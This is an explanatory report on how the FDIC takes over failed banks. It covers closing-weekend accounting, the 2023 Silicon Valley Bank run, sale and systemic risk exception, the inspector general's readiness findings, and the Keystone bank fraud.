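A payroll contractor pays the employees. The payroll manager helps approve their timesheets, and the financial manager may confirm the hours of those who worked on the accounts.

Employees who help with a closing may lose their jobs afterward. Umpqua expected to keep only about a third of the Clark County staff, and on Friday evening it was too early to tell employees who would stay. The uncertainty was hard on them, but it may have helped the FDIC, because those hoping for a job with Umpqua had a reason to make a good impression.

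How the FDIC treats people probably matters too. Many of its staff had worked at banks that failed, and they told the Clark County employees so. Lisa Stapleton, an assistant loan officer, said their empathy had made the weekend a little more pleasant. The employees presumably blamed mainly the managers who had run the bank, which made it easier to cooperate with the people taking over.

### Closing the books

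The accounting team has to establish what the failed bank owned and owed on the day it closed, and divide those assets and debts between the buyer and the receiver. The FDIC calls this the proforma process. Under its 2011 manual, the FDIC limits how many people enter on the first night, so the accounting team usually sends no more than seven. They are the financial manager, the team leader and specialists in areas such as deposits, loans and tax. Others join later.

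**Fixing the balances.** On Friday night the team makes sure that the bank's systems process its last day of transactions, including loan payments and cash machine withdrawals. It lets the usual overnight processing run, but some systems add interest through Sunday, and the team has to reverse the excess. A bank that pays 3.65 percent on $200 million in deposits owes $20,000 a day in interest, so two extra days would overstate its debts by $40,000.

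**Checking every account.** On Saturday morning the team gets the final ledger and divides the accounts among its members. Each account, or group of related accounts, has a folder called a jacket. It contains a description of what the bank used the account for, evidence for the balance and a record of who will own the account after the sale.

The evidence depends on the account. For securities, a specialist checks the list with the bank's finance staff, compares it with a statement from the company that holds them, and sends it to FDIC specialists in Washington for current prices. For deposits, the individual accounts, the ledger and the FDIC's claims system must all match. Two more senior members of the team review each jacket before approving it.

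This process aims to produce a reasonably accurate balance sheet, and the team can correct mistakes later. The FDIC says the process is not an audit. A full audit would presumably be more reliable, but it would keep the bank closed much longer.

**Dividing the accounts.** The sale contract specifies which items go to the buyer. The accountants cannot change those terms without a formal amendment, and they ask the FDIC's lawyers about anything unclear. Two senior accountants and an official from the buyer then check the result.

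Companies the bank owns don't fail with it. If the buyer doesn't take one, the receiver keeps the bank's shares in it and arranges for new officers. The bank's parent company may also stay outside the receivership, as Community Bankshares did in LaGrange, according to FDIC's *Failed Bank Information for Community Bank and Trust* (2026).

**Calculating the first payment.** Suppose a bank has $200 million in assets on its books and $190 million in deposits. The buyer has agreed to take the insured deposits, the cash and the securities, and to pay a $1 million premium. During the weekend, the accountants add $400,000 in checks that customers deposited late on Friday and reduce the value of the securities by $1 million to match current prices.

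| $ million | Ledger | Correction | Confirmed balance | Buyer | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and uncollected checks | 20.0 | +0.4 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 0 |
| Securities | 40.0 | −1.0 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 0 |
| Loans | 140.0 | 0 | 140.0 | 0 | 140.0 |
| **Total assets** | **200.0** | **−0.6** | **199.4** | **59.4** | **140.0** |
| Insured deposits | 180.0 | +0.4 | 180.4 | 180.4 | 0 |
| Uninsured deposits | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
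| **Total deposits** | **190.0** | **+0.4** | **190.4** | **180.4** | **10.0** |

The buyer takes on $180.4 million in deposits but receives only $59.4 million in assets, a gap of $121 million. After subtracting the premium, the FDIC owes the buyer $120 million. The receiver-in-charge or the closing manager signs the payment request, and the FDIC can send the money on the first business day.

The receiver keeps the loans on its books at $140 million for now, although they are probably worth much less. In the months after the closing, it finds out how much they will bring in.

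**Handing over.** When the accounts are ready, the financial manager presents them to the buyer at a final meeting. The FDIC and the buyer each use their part of the accounts as the starting point for their own books. If there is no buyer and the FDIC pays depositors directly, it doesn't need the meeting and only has to set up the receivership's accounts.

### Reopening the doors

Heritage reopened on Saturday morning, a normal business day for the bank. Rickey McCullough of the FDIC stood at the front door and answered questions about checks, cash machines and safe deposit boxes. One customer, Bill Hess, arrived with an empty briefcase, intending to withdraw all his money. After McCullough talked to him and his wife, Hess left with the briefcase still empty. Another customer withdrew most of her money, but there was no run.

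The terms of the sale made this easier. MB Financial took every deposit, including money above the insurance limit, so nobody had to work out which deposits were insured. It also took the loans, and the FDIC agreed to cover at least 80 percent of the losses on some of them. The FDIC paid MB about $3.5 million at the start, but the failure could eventually cost the insurance fund $41 million, according to CBS's *"60 Minutes" Is a Fly on the Wall*.

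In LaGrange, the branches reopened on Monday, May 4. The FDIC ran a telephone line until 9 p.m. on Friday and for part of Saturday and Sunday. The buyer, Anchor Bank, had taken only insured deposits. About $27 million, or 10 percent of the total, appeared to be above the insurance limit. The depositors who held that money needed individual answers, so the FDIC asked them to call for an appointment.

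### What is unfinished on Monday

The $27 million was an estimate because the bank's records might not show clearly who owned each account. All of a couple's $700,000 is insured if each has $200,000 alone and they share a joint account of $300,000, even though the total might seem well over the limit. Depositors who thought they might be over the limit could discuss their accounts with an FDIC claims agent and, from Monday, check their coverage online.

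The two banks were also still running separately. Georgia's banking department told customers of both to keep using their existing branches until Anchor had combined the deposit records. Anyone with accounts at both banks would have separate insurance coverage for at least six months, which gave them time to move money if their combined total was over the insurance limit.

Anchor could not be sure of keeping its new customers. Until they signed a new agreement, they could withdraw money from certificates of deposit without the usual penalty for early withdrawal. A customer who disliked Anchor's rates could therefore leave immediately, unless the deposit was security for a loan.

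Suppliers and landlords with unpaid bills had to file claims. Some borrowers did not yet know who owned their loans, so the FDIC told them to keep paying as before. The FDIC's investigators can secure the evidence in a weekend, but deciding whether to sue a former director usually takes longer.

The weekend's accounts also need correcting. A settlement agent, who attends the final meeting with the buyer, takes over this work from the accounting team. Suppose the invented bank's buyer discovers in August that a $50,000 deposit appeared twice in the records. The FDIC paid the buyer to take on $180.4 million in deposits, but the correct figure was $180.35 million, so the buyer must return $50,000. The FDIC leaves its original opening balances unchanged and records the correction as a separate entry, so anyone can later see what the team believed on the closing weekend.

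If the LaGrange contract has the usual settlement period of up to 364 days, the FDIC and Anchor can keep making corrections until the end of April 2027.

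## Silicon Valley Bank: a takeover with one day's notice

Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday, March 10, 2023, less than a day after the FDIC learned that it might. The bank had no buyer and closed in the middle of the morning. It was based in Santa Clara, California, and had $209 billion in assets. Most of its customers were young technology and health care companies and the investors who funded them.

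### The run

The bank had bought large amounts of long-term bonds while interest rates were low, and rates had since risen. When new bonds pay 4 percent, a ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent is worth about 80 cents on the dollar. A bank that intends to hold such a bond to maturity can keep it on its books at roughly the purchase price. But if depositors want their money back, the bank may have to sell the bond and take the loss. At the end of 2022, the bank had about $15 billion of these unrecorded losses and about $16 billion in capital.

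On Wednesday, March 8, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of securities and wanted to raise capital, as Martin Gruenberg, then chairman of the FDIC, recalled in a 2024 speech. The ratings agency Moody's downgraded the bank that evening, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and well-known investors began urging start-ups to take their money out. The announcement came at a bad time, because Silvergate, a bank popular with the cryptocurrency industry, had said the same day that it was shutting down.

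The bank's shares fell 30 percent when markets opened on Thursday and were eventually down 60 percent, according to Axios' *Timeline* (2023). Greg Becker, the chief executive, asked customers on a video call to "stay calm." The bank also had to tell Goldman Sachs, which was arranging its share sale, how much money was leaving, and that effectively ended the sale. By the end of the day, customers had ordered withdrawals of $42 billion, roughly a quarter of the bank's deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual had lost about $17 billion in ten days.

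The customers who left were mostly the large ones, and a few hundred companies can empty a bank much faster than a line of savers at a branch. *Dissecting Depositor Flight* (FDIC, 2026), a staff study, used transaction records from three banks that failed in spring 2023. Fully insured retail customers generally stayed until the banks failed. The largest depositors were much more likely to run than other uninsured depositors, and those who ran took out nearly everything, including money in accounts they may have needed for daily business.

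### Why regulators did not wait until Friday evening

The FDIC learned on Thursday evening that the bank might fail. According to California's closing order, the bank ended that day about $958 million short of cash. Staff at the Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal regulator, spent the night helping it look for securities to pledge for an emergency loan. The bank owned plenty, but it could not move enough to the Federal Reserve in time.

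On Friday morning the bank told the Federal Reserve that it expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion that day. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, later gave Congress that figure. The bank still held about $119 billion in deposits, about 88 percent of them uninsured, according to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency. The expected withdrawals were therefore nearly as large as the bank's uninsured deposits, which were about $105 billion.

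California's banking regulator closed the bank at 11:15 a.m. Eastern time (8:15 a.m. in Santa Clara). Waiting until 5 p.m. in California would have allowed almost nine more hours of withdrawal requests, which the bank could not have paid in full. Customers early in the queue would have been paid and later ones refused. If the bank had somehow borrowed enough to pay all $100 billion in withdrawals, only about $19 billion in deposits would have remained, most of it insured, and the insurance fund would have borne most of the bank's losses.

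The usual reasons for waiting until Friday evening were also much weaker. The run was already public, so a quiet closure could not prevent it, and no buyer was preparing to take over that evening.

Closing the bank in the morning still had a drawback, because customers of other banks had the rest of the business day to react. Sweet (2023), in *Silicon Valley Bank has officially failed after less than a day*, was reporting the takeover for the Associated Press by 11:55 a.m. Eastern. Signature Bank in New York lost about a fifth of its deposits that day. Liberty Street Economics (2024), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked for banks whose net payments were more than five standard deviations below normal and found that five had suffered a run on Friday. But leaving Silicon Valley Bank open while it visibly failed to make payments all afternoon would probably have caused at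 least as much alarm.

California's regulator said the bank had been "in sound financial condition" before Thursday's withdrawals, according to Banking Exchange's *FDIC Assumes Control of Silicon Valley Bank*. Yet the regulator closed the bank the next day for both insolvency and lack of cash. The bank had looked solvent only as long as it could avoid selling its bonds, so the regulator's description is hard to defend if "sound" means able to survive a large withdrawal.

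### The first plan covered only insured deposits

The FDIC had to choose a method overnight. It set up the Deposit Insurance National Bank of Santa Clara, a temporary bank of the limited kind it uses to pay insured depositors, and moved the insured deposits there. Hunton's *Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), an alert sent to the law firm's clients on Friday, said those customers would have their money by Monday morning. The alert mistakenly called the new institution a bridge bank, which would have kept the lending business running too.

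This was a normal choice for a bank with no buyer, since on Friday nobody had approved an exception to the least cost test.

It suited this bank badly, however, because only about $14 billion of its $119 billion in deposits was insured. The owners of the other $105 billion would get an advance dividend within the next week and a certificate for the rest of their claim. The FDIC did not say how large the dividend would be.

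Suppose a software company had $5 million at the bank and had to pay its staff $400,000 on Wednesday. It could count on $250,000 on Monday. An advance dividend of 50 percent on the other $4.75 million would bring nearly $2.4 million, enough for the payroll, but the company could not know whether it would arrive by Wednesday. The company might have to borrow at short notice or delay wages even if it eventually recovered 90 percent of its deposit.

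Thousands of companies had a similar problem. The law firm Cooley, which advises many start-ups, wrote in *Recent Developments* (2023) that the failure had caused significant uncertainty about access to accounts. Reuters journalist Shalal (2023) described heavy pressure on Washington from California's technology industry. The industry had its own money at stake, but its warnings about missed payrolls were plausible.

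The bank's employees were also uncertain. On Friday evening the FDIC offered them 45 days of work at one and a half times their normal pay. Alexander Rolfe, a consultant quoted in *Delay in creation of Silicon Valley bridge bank may complicate resolution* (Wang, 2023), said that regulators usually announce a bridge bank together with the closure. Employees and customers then learn of the failure and the new chief executive at the same time. At Silicon Valley Bank they had to wait until Monday to learn who the new chief executive was.

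### The weekend auction

The FDIC tried to sell the bank before Monday. The auction reportedly began late on Saturday, with bids due on Sunday afternoon, so possible buyers had less than a day to value a $209 billion bank.

They also had little information. The bank could not fill a data room quickly, and this hindered the sale, according to a speech by Travis Hill, then the FDIC's vice chairman, reported by Nicodemus (2023). Even with a good data room, bidders would not have known how many customers would stay. A bank that took on all the deposits might have had to find $100 billion in cash on Monday morning.

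Two early candidates, PNC and the Royal Bank of Canada, backed away, according to Al Jazeera's *Timeline*. The FDIC received two bids. One was invalid because the bidder's board had not approved it. The FDIC calculated that the other would cost its fund more than liquidating the bank, so it could not accept that bid under the least cost test.

### Sunday's decision to protect every depositor

Officials had been preparing the systemic risk exception while the auction was still running. According to GAO's review, staff at the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency called banks over the weekend to ask how much money was leaving and how much cash they had. Several banks with large uninsured deposits were already struggling to meet withdrawals on Friday, according to FDIC documents. Treasury staff met investors, asset managers and a venture capital trade association.

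Regulators concluded that losses for uninsured depositors would set off runs at similar banks. Those banks would then cut their lending, and companies would miss payrolls. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve voted unanimously to recommend the exception for both Silicon Valley Bank and Signature. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen met President Biden on Sunday afternoon and approved it.

New York's regulator closed Signature shortly after 6 p.m. At about 6:37 p.m., according to Lowenstein Sandler, the government announced that depositors at both banks would get all their money. Silicon Valley Bank had closed a little over 54 hours earlier, allowing for the clocks going forward that Sunday. The Federal Reserve also created a program that let other banks borrow against their bonds for up to a year, so that they would not have to sell the bonds at a loss to pay depositors.

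Officials had invoked the exception five times in 2008 and 2009, but never for a bank already in receivership, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). Congress had meant it for resolving failed banks, so 2023 was arguably the first time officials used it as intended.

People still dispute whether the guarantee was necessary. Gruenberg told Congress that without it "there would have been a contagion," according to Axios' *Key takeaways from first major Silicon Valley Bank collapse hearing* (2023). The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the failure of two mid-sized banks posed little risk by itself, and that other banks might have survived the withdrawals on their own.

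There was a wider run. Liberty Street Economics counted 19 banks that had runs on Monday, two of which had also had one on Friday. The Monday runs came after the guarantee, so it did not calm everyone at once, perhaps because it legally covered only two banks and depositors elsewhere had to guess whether the government would do the same for them.

According to GAO, withdrawals from banks outside the 25 largest slowed that week and stabilized the next. GAO judged that the FDIC's actions had probably helped, but said it was unclear what would have happened without them. The new lending program began at the same time, which makes the effect of the guarantee even harder to isolate. But when officials made the decision on Sunday evening, they knew that runs were already under way and had no way to test whether they would stop.

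### The bridge bank and the sale to First Citizens

On Monday, March 13, the FDIC moved all the deposits and nearly all the assets into a bridge bank. It announced that customers could again use their cards, write checks and withdraw cash, and that borrowers were to keep making payments as usual. The FDIC removed the senior managers and appointed Tim Mayopoulos, a former head of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, as chief executive. Shareholders and some of the bank's lenders got no protection.

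The FDIC then reopened the auction. On March 20 it gave bidders more time and let them bid separately for the bank's private banking business. By March 24 it had received 27 bids from 18 bidders, compared with two bids on the first weekend.

On Sunday, March 26, it agreed to sell the business to First Citizens, the North Carolina bank that bought United Fidelity in 2026. The 17 branches opened under their new owner on Monday, March 27. These were the main terms:

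- First Citizens took on the deposits, by then about $56 billion.
- It bought about $72 billion in assets, mainly loans, at a discount of $16.5 billion, or 23 percent.
- About $90 billion in securities and other assets stayed with the FDIC as receiver.
- The FDIC agreed to share losses on the commercial loans.
- The FDIC also received rights worth up to $500 million if First Citizens' share price rose.

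### What the guarantee cost

The FDIC first estimated that Silicon Valley Bank's failure would cost its fund about $20 billion. Most of its later estimates combine the bank with Signature Bank. In March 2024 the FDIC put the total for both at $22.5 billion, of which $19.2 billion came from protecting uninsured depositors. By September 30, 2025, it had cut its estimate for protecting uninsured depositors to $16.7 billion, and the Congressional Research Service was still using that figure in July 2026.

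The two banks had roughly $164 billion in uninsured deposits when they failed, based on the percentages in GAO's review. A loss of $16.7 billion is about 10 percent of that, so uninsured depositors who could wait would have recovered about 90 percent on average. But a hurried liquidation might have recovered less, and many companies could not wait.

Other banks are paying the bill through a special charge. It applies to 110 banks that each had more than $5 billion in uninsured deposits, roughly the banks that a wider run would have threatened most. By the end of 2025 the FDIC had collected $14.7 billion and was still owed $2.0 billion, according to the *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report to the Board* (Gentry, 2025).

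### Signature and First Republic

The FDIC had two days' notice at Signature and much more at First Republic, a San Francisco bank with many wealthy customers. The first four rows come from the FDIC Office of Inspector General.

| | Silicon Valley Bank | Signature | First Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $209 billion | $110.4 billion | $229.1 billion |
| Warning | March 9: FDIC hears of possible failure | March 10: FDIC hears of possible failure | March 10: heavy withdrawals begin |
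| Receivership | March 10 | March 12 | May 1 |
| **Time from warning to receivership** | **1 day** | **2 days** | **48 days of close monitoring, then 4 days from the start of marketing** |
| Time from receivership to announced sale | 16 days | 7 days | Same day |
| Buyer | First Citizens | Flagstar | JPMorgan Chase |
| Systemic risk exception | Yes | Yes | No |

First Republic lost a large amount of deposits after the first two failures. It would have lost nearly half of them without cash from other banks, according to American Banker. That support gave the FDIC seven weeks to prepare. The agency began marketing the bank on Thursday, April 27, and before business on Monday JPMorgan agreed to take all the deposits and nearly all the assets. The FDIC did not set up a bridge bank, and uninsured depositors lost nothing.

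The FDIC first estimated that First Republic's failure would cost its fund about $13 billion, or 5.7 percent of the bank's assets. Its first estimate for Silicon Valley Bank was 9.6 percent. The FDIC had seven weeks to prepare for First Republic, which probably explains part of the difference, but the two banks had different loans and First Republic had a very strong buyer. First Republic's managers also spent those weeks trying to save the bank, so the comparison doesn't show how much preparation alone reduces losses.

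### Would another approach have cost less?

Hill has been the most prominent critic of how regulators handled the first weekend. He argued that they should have worked harder for an immediate sale and might have involved the White House, according to American Banker's *FDIC's Hill*. In his view, putting the failed bank into a bridge bank made buyers less confident in it. Fox Business' *FDIC official says agency was slow to sell failed SVB* reported that some members of Congress went further, suggesting a quick sale might have avoided the need to protect all depositors at both banks.

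The second argument is weaker for Signature, which had a run on Friday, before any weekend sale could have been announced. A sale on Sunday might have reassured its customers, but by then the bank also needed cash to open on Monday.

Adam Smith, a lawyer quoted by Wang, thought the weekend had shown that a buyer could not be found in a couple of days. The later auction supports him, since two more weeks brought in many more bids. But while the FDIC waited, the bank lost customers who were a large part of what a buyer would have been paying for. Its deposits fell 53 percent, from about $119 billion to $56 billion, before First Citizens took over. More time before the failure would clearly have helped, but the benefit of more time afterward is much less certain.

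Rolfe expected Signature Bank to be easier to sell than Silicon Valley Bank because the FDIC put Signature straight into a bridge bank, whereas it had already begun to split up Silicon Valley Bank. Signature did find a buyer sooner, but its deposits fell 62 percent in a week, from $88.6 billion to about $34 billion. A small part of that fall came from cryptocurrency-linked deposits that Flagstar, the buyer, did not take. This suggests that starting with a bridge bank did little to keep depositors.

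A bridge bank on Friday would also have left the main problem unsolved, because without the systemic risk exception the FDIC would still have had to leave most uninsured deposits out of it. The bridge bank could have reassured employees and borrowers three days earlier, which might have helped, but the software company in the example would have been just as worried about Wednesday's payroll.

Hill said in April 2023 that the FDIC needed to be open to all bidders, according to MLex's *US FDIC's Hill addresses recent bank failures* (2023). Private equity firms could not have taken on the deposits without a charter, and a joint bid with a bank would have been hard to arrange in a day. Very large banks were more realistic buyers. JPMorgan's purchase of First Republic shows how useful such a buyer can be, but it also made the country's largest bank larger.

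The timing of the systemic risk exception may have mattered more than the bidding rules. On Sunday, the FDIC rejected the only valid bid because it would have cost more than liquidation. A few hours later, the government used the exception to guarantee every deposit, which also cost more than liquidation. Suppose liquidation would have cost the fund $8 billion, the bid $12 billion, and a bridge bank with every deposit guaranteed $20 billion. The least cost test would reject the bid, even though it was $8 billion cheaper than the guarantee.

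These numbers are invented, and the real bid may have been worse than the bridge bank. It might also have left uninsured depositors unprotected. Still, if officials already expect to use the exception, they should compare each bid with the guarantee they are about to give. They could also tell bidders in advance that the least cost test might not apply, which could attract better offers. But bidders who knew a rescue was coming might ask the FDIC to bear more of the losses.

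Hill is probably right that an acceptable weekend sale would have been cheaper than a bridge bank, but it is much less clear that such a sale was possible. The bank had almost no usable data ready for bidders, and nobody could tell them how many customers would return on Monday.

### How long each stage took

The shareholders and directors lost legal control of the bank all at once, at 11:15 a.m. on Friday. According to Hill, the run had begun in earnest less than 24 hours earlier.

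Restoring normal service took three days. United Fidelity's customers could use their cards all weekend, but even insured customers of Silicon Valley Bank had to wait until Monday for their money. The FDIC could release all deposits by the usual Monday deadline only because the government made an exception to the rules on Sunday evening. Without it, insured customers would still have been paid on time, but most of the money would have stayed in the receivership.

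The sale took 16 days, but the receivership continued long afterward. In December 2025, almost three years after the failure, a rule in the Federal Register (2025) stated that the FDIC would not know its exact losses on the two March failures until it ended both receiverships.

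## Where fast takeovers go wrong

The FDIC had full legal control of Silicon Valley Bank from the moment California closed it, but some FDIC staff did not know which executive was in charge of the response. In December 2024 the FDIC Office of Inspector General published an evaluation of how ready the agency had been for the spring 2023 failures of banks with at least $100 billion in assets.

From March to October 2024, the evaluators interviewed officials, studied the FDIC's procedures and its plans for the three failed banks, and read the agency's own reviews of what had gone wrong. They concentrated on the preparations made between January 2022 and February 2023. Their standard was the FDIC's internal crisis framework, which calls for planning, training, exercises and follow-up. They concluded that the agency's readiness was "not sufficiently mature" for a consistently efficient response,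 but they did not estimate how much delay or expense each weakness had caused.

Many of the problems arose between two FDIC divisions, both of which are needed when a large bank fails. The division for large and complex institutions leads the resolution of banks above $100 billion. The older resolutions division has far more practice, because it handles smaller failures and manages the assets left in every receivership.

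### Too few people

At the end of 2022, the FDIC's large-bank division had 286 employees for 341 authorized positions. In its resolution readiness branch, which plans and leads these takeovers, 28 of 97 positions were vacant in February 2023, days before Silicon Valley Bank failed. Some of the vacancies were recent, because the FDIC had approved 13 of the 97 positions only in December.

The division had begun estimating how many people a large failure would require. Its draft showed a shortage of 66, including 26 in public communications and 23 in keeping the bank's operations running. It had no figure yet for claims staff, except that the number would be "large." The draft also left unclear whether the resolutions division could fill some of the gaps.

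In 2023 the shortage led to long hours and heavy travel, and it strained relations between the two divisions. The obvious remedy is to count the people needed in advance and recruit them. The FDIC aimed to halve the large-bank division's vacancies during 2023 but failed because employees kept leaving. At the end of the year, the division was 84 people short of its authorized level, which had risen.

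### Instructions still in draft

The FDIC's general framework for large failures was about six months old and still a draft when Silicon Valley Bank failed. The accompanying step-by-step guides contained 35 unresolved items that staff had marked high priority. One guide omitted the receiver-in-charge and the closing manager. Another lacked a method for estimating a bridge bank's value, which the FDIC needs for the least-cost test.

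Staff in the resolutions division generally did not know the framework, so they used their own procedures for smaller banks. They also did not receive Silicon Valley Bank's plan for its own failure until March 9, 2023, the day before the bank closed, though the large-bank division had held it since December. The plan was poor, but they could have learned something from it about the bank's people and systems.

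These mistakes were fairly easy to fix. The divisions needed to write the guides together, finish them, and share each bank's plans before they were urgently needed.

### Jobs that nobody had practiced

In November 2022 a senior FDIC official told an advisory committee that a large regional bank would probably fail by running out of cash, and would do so quickly. But the framework still assumed that the two divisions would settle who did what during the heightened monitoring phase. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature later failed without going through that phase.

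The FDIC did hold an exercise about Signature that same month. Staff from one branch discussed three questions and concluded that the bank would probably be liquidated, but they did not simulate a takeover. The branch had also drafted a proposal for a full simulation of a bridge bank involving both divisions, but the real failures happened before it was held.

The lack of practice showed in small ways. The two divisions duplicated work and sent the failed banks' employees several requests for the same kind of data. The FDIC had planned to hire outsiders as directors of its bridge banks, but had no time to find them, so it used its own officials. Some of those officials said they would have benefited from training. A web-based course for the job had been on the FDIC's internal website since 2018, but nobody had told them they might need it.

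The FDIC worked quickly where it had prepared. It had templates for setting up a bridge bank and an established executive search program, and it soon had both bridge banks running under outside chief executives. It also quickly offered retention packages to thousands of their employees. In its reply to the FDIC Office of Inspector General, the agency cited the speed and size of the failures and said its existing framework had let it "act swiftly." That is a reasonable defense of the overall result, but it also supports preparing the rest of the work in advance.

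### Securing a large bank's computers

At the Bank of Clark County, three FDIC employees could begin to secure the systems by handing one manager a thumb drive. A large bank has many more systems, spread over more places. Between December 2021 and May 2022, technology staff from the two divisions met to work out what they would need for such a bank, and identified 15 significant gaps. One was that the FDIC's process for securing a failed bank's computer systems could not be scaled up enough.

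Suppose a specialist needs half an hour per system to find the administrators' accounts, change the passwords and check that nobody else can get in. Four specialists could secure 40 systems in five hours, before midnight on Friday. Securing 1,000 systems would take them 125 hours, or more than five days of continuous work. A hundred specialists could do it in five hours, but only if the FDIC had that many and knew where all the systems were.

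The FDIC had not closed the broader gap by spring 2023. It relied instead on the failed banks' own systems and staff, which worked because the employees cooperated. Relying on staff would be much riskier if the custodian suspected that some of them wanted to copy or destroy data, because it would need to shut out the people with the passwords.

Part of the problem was that nobody was clearly responsible for the work. The FDIC's chief information officer apparently had no part in setting up the large-bank division in 2019. In 2023 that division's technology staff expected the resolutions division to do most of the technical work, then found that they had significant duties themselves and no written guide. At the end of the year the FDIC reported that the risks remained and that the failures had exposed new gaps. In March 2024 it still listed the risk that its systems would be unable to take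 in a large bank's data.

None of the 11 recommendations specifically addresses securing a bank's computers. The closest one calls for a committee to monitor the FDIC's technology and staffing needs. The agency has also retired the memo that divided technical work between its divisions, and plans to cover technology separately within each area, such as claims or accounting. That may work for claims software, but someone still has to secure the bank's whole network at once.

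The FDIC has a similar problem in its own offices. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Unimplemented Recommendations* (2026) lists recommendations to notify technology staff of a dismissal no later than the employee is told, and to set timetables for cutting off access. A custodian that removes a company's executives on a Friday evening has to coordinate the same steps on unfamiliar systems.

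### Hiring help in an emergency

The FDIC fills some gaps with outside firms. It awarded 212 contract actions worth $450 million for the three bank failures of 2023. The FDIC Office of Inspector General examined two of these actions, both for financial advice, in *The FDIC's Procurement of Resolution and Receivership Services* (2025).

The FDIC had signed standing agreements with six advisory firms in 2021, but only one had the right experience for a US regional bank. The other five specialized in international work. The FDIC did not discover this until March 2023 because it had not reviewed the list earlier.

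The FDIC hired the suitable firm on March 11, the day after Silicon Valley Bank failed, at a rough estimate of $12 million. Five days later the tentative price was $21.5 million. A second firm, from outside the list, started work that month without a final contract, which came in May, when most of the work was done. The contract tied a fee to the "sales price" of First Republic without clearly defining the term. The FDIC expected to pay $5.5 million, but accepted the firm's interpretation and paid $13.5 million.

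The agency was also careless about who saw its data. It classed all the second firm's work as high risk, so only US citizens could do it. In mid-May, the firm requested a waiver for four noncitizens. FDIC officials took the four names off the list of key staff and the firm withdrew its request, but nobody checked what work the four had already done or what information they had seen. At a technology company, an unchecked contractor with access to valuable files could be a much more serious problem than one who charges too much.

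The FDIC's emergency rules allow it to skip competitive bidding and postpone paperwork, which makes sense when a bank is hours from failing. But the FDIC can agree on prices, vet firms and train people to supervise them long before a crisis. In 2023, the section that handles sales of large banks had only one employee with the training required to monitor a contract.

The auditors made ten recommendations, including an emergency contracting team, regular exercises and a review of the four contractors' access. The FDIC agreed to all of them. Two were still open on November 1, 2026: regular reviews of the list of advisory firms, and emergency contracting training for managers and staff.

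### What the FDIC has repaired

The FDIC also accepted all 11 recommendations from the readiness evaluation and promised to complete them by June 30, 2026. The last column shows their status on November 1, 2026.

| Fault | Recommended remedy | FDIC's target | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few staff and weak technology | Set up an agency-wide committee to monitor both | March 2025 | **Open** |
| Unfinished procedures | Fill the important gaps in the framework and guides | March 2025 | Closed |
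| Procedures written by one division | Have other divisions help write and review them | December 2025 | Closed |
| Outdated plans for individual banks | Move all the FDIC's own plans to a newer format | March 2025 | Closed |
| Plans not shared | Have other divisions review them | March 2025 | Closed |
| Untrained staff | Train the people with key roles | June 2026 | **Open** |
| No joint practice | Hold regular exercises across divisions | June 2026 | Closed |
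| Unclear division of work | Complete the memos on who does what | December 2024 | Closed |
| Lessons not followed up | Track the most important ones | December 2025 | Closed |
| No internal reviews | Review planning for large failures regularly | September 2025 | Closed |
| No overall measure of readiness | Start a regular assessment | March 2025 | Closed |

Work still listed as "open" may be finished and waiting for the inspector general to check it. Still, the committee was 19 months past its target date, and it is meant to fix the shortages that the evaluators considered an underlying cause of the other faults.

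Closed recommendations are also weaker evidence than a successful takeover. The FDIC can show that it holds exercises, but no bank above $100 billion has failed since 2023, so they have not been tested on a failure of that size since then. The inspector general's reviews of the 2023 failures are not complete. A newer review, of how the FDIC values large failed banks, had five open recommendations in November 2026, including one on valuing unusual assets. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Ongoing Work* (2026) lists another review, of how the agency markets such banks, as still under way.

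### A smaller agency

While the FDIC was making these repairs, its staff shrank by about a fifth, from more than 6,300 employees at the start of 2025 to just over 5,000 a year later, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026). Most left through government programs that encouraged resignation or early retirement, and others through normal turnover. Federal agencies also had orders to hire no more than one person for every four who left.

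The FDIC's resolution divisions also lost staff. The large-bank division lost more than 20 percent, with significant losses in the readiness branch, which had been short of people in 2023. The resolutions division lost 22 percent of the staff it had at the start of 2025, and about 28 percent of those who remained could retire during 2026. The divisions that provide technology, contracting and legal help during a failure also shrank, so the FDIC has fewer employees from other divisions to train as a reserve.

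The FDIC Office of Inspector General credited the agency with considerable progress coordinating its divisions and said the full effect of the cuts was still unknown. The 2026 closings suggest that the FDIC can still handle ordinary failures. It had a buyer ready for United Fidelity, the largest of the banks closed. But three failures the size of those in 2023 would need far more people, and experienced staff who have retired are hard to replace quickly.

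### Keystone's buried records

More staff and better training would have only partly helped at the First National Bank of Keystone in West Virginia, where managers hid what the bank really owned. The bank tried 19 times to bundle risky home loans into securities for sale and failed every time, according to Pasley's *Trapped in a hole of their own digging*. Its managers falsified reports to hide the losses from examiners and from the bank's own directors, lawyers and accountants.

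In its biggest deception, Keystone kept $515 million in loans on its books as if they were still earning money, though it had already sold them, according to American Banker's *West Virginia Bank, Once a Profit Leader, Shut by OCC*. Those loans made up nearly half of the bank's reported $1.1 billion in assets.

Examiners had met resistance at Keystone for years. In 1996, the bank did not give them basic documents such as its general ledger. According to Bank Director's *The Collapse of Keystone*, the managers planned to stall until the examiners had to leave for their next bank. Withholding a bank's books can itself be a legal ground for closing it, so the regulator arguably had the power to act three years before it did, but it lacked proof of how bad the bank's condition was.

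During the final examination, Terry Church, a senior executive, told employees to alter some records and conceal others. On August 12 and 15, 1999, workers from her hardware store and farm helped bank employees remove and bury records, according to the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Church* (2001). Federal investigators later dug up bank records on her farm, and she faced charges of obstructing the investigation.

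The examiners uncovered the fraud without the buried papers. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2000) explained that they could not verify the loans and discovered in late August that the bank had already sold them. Managers can bury their own copy of a record, but after a sale, the buyer and the companies that collect the payments have records too. Checking with such outsiders early is the best remedy for dishonest books. The inspector general thought Keystone's examiners might have relied too heavily on the bank's audited accounts instead, American Banker's *Treasury* reported.

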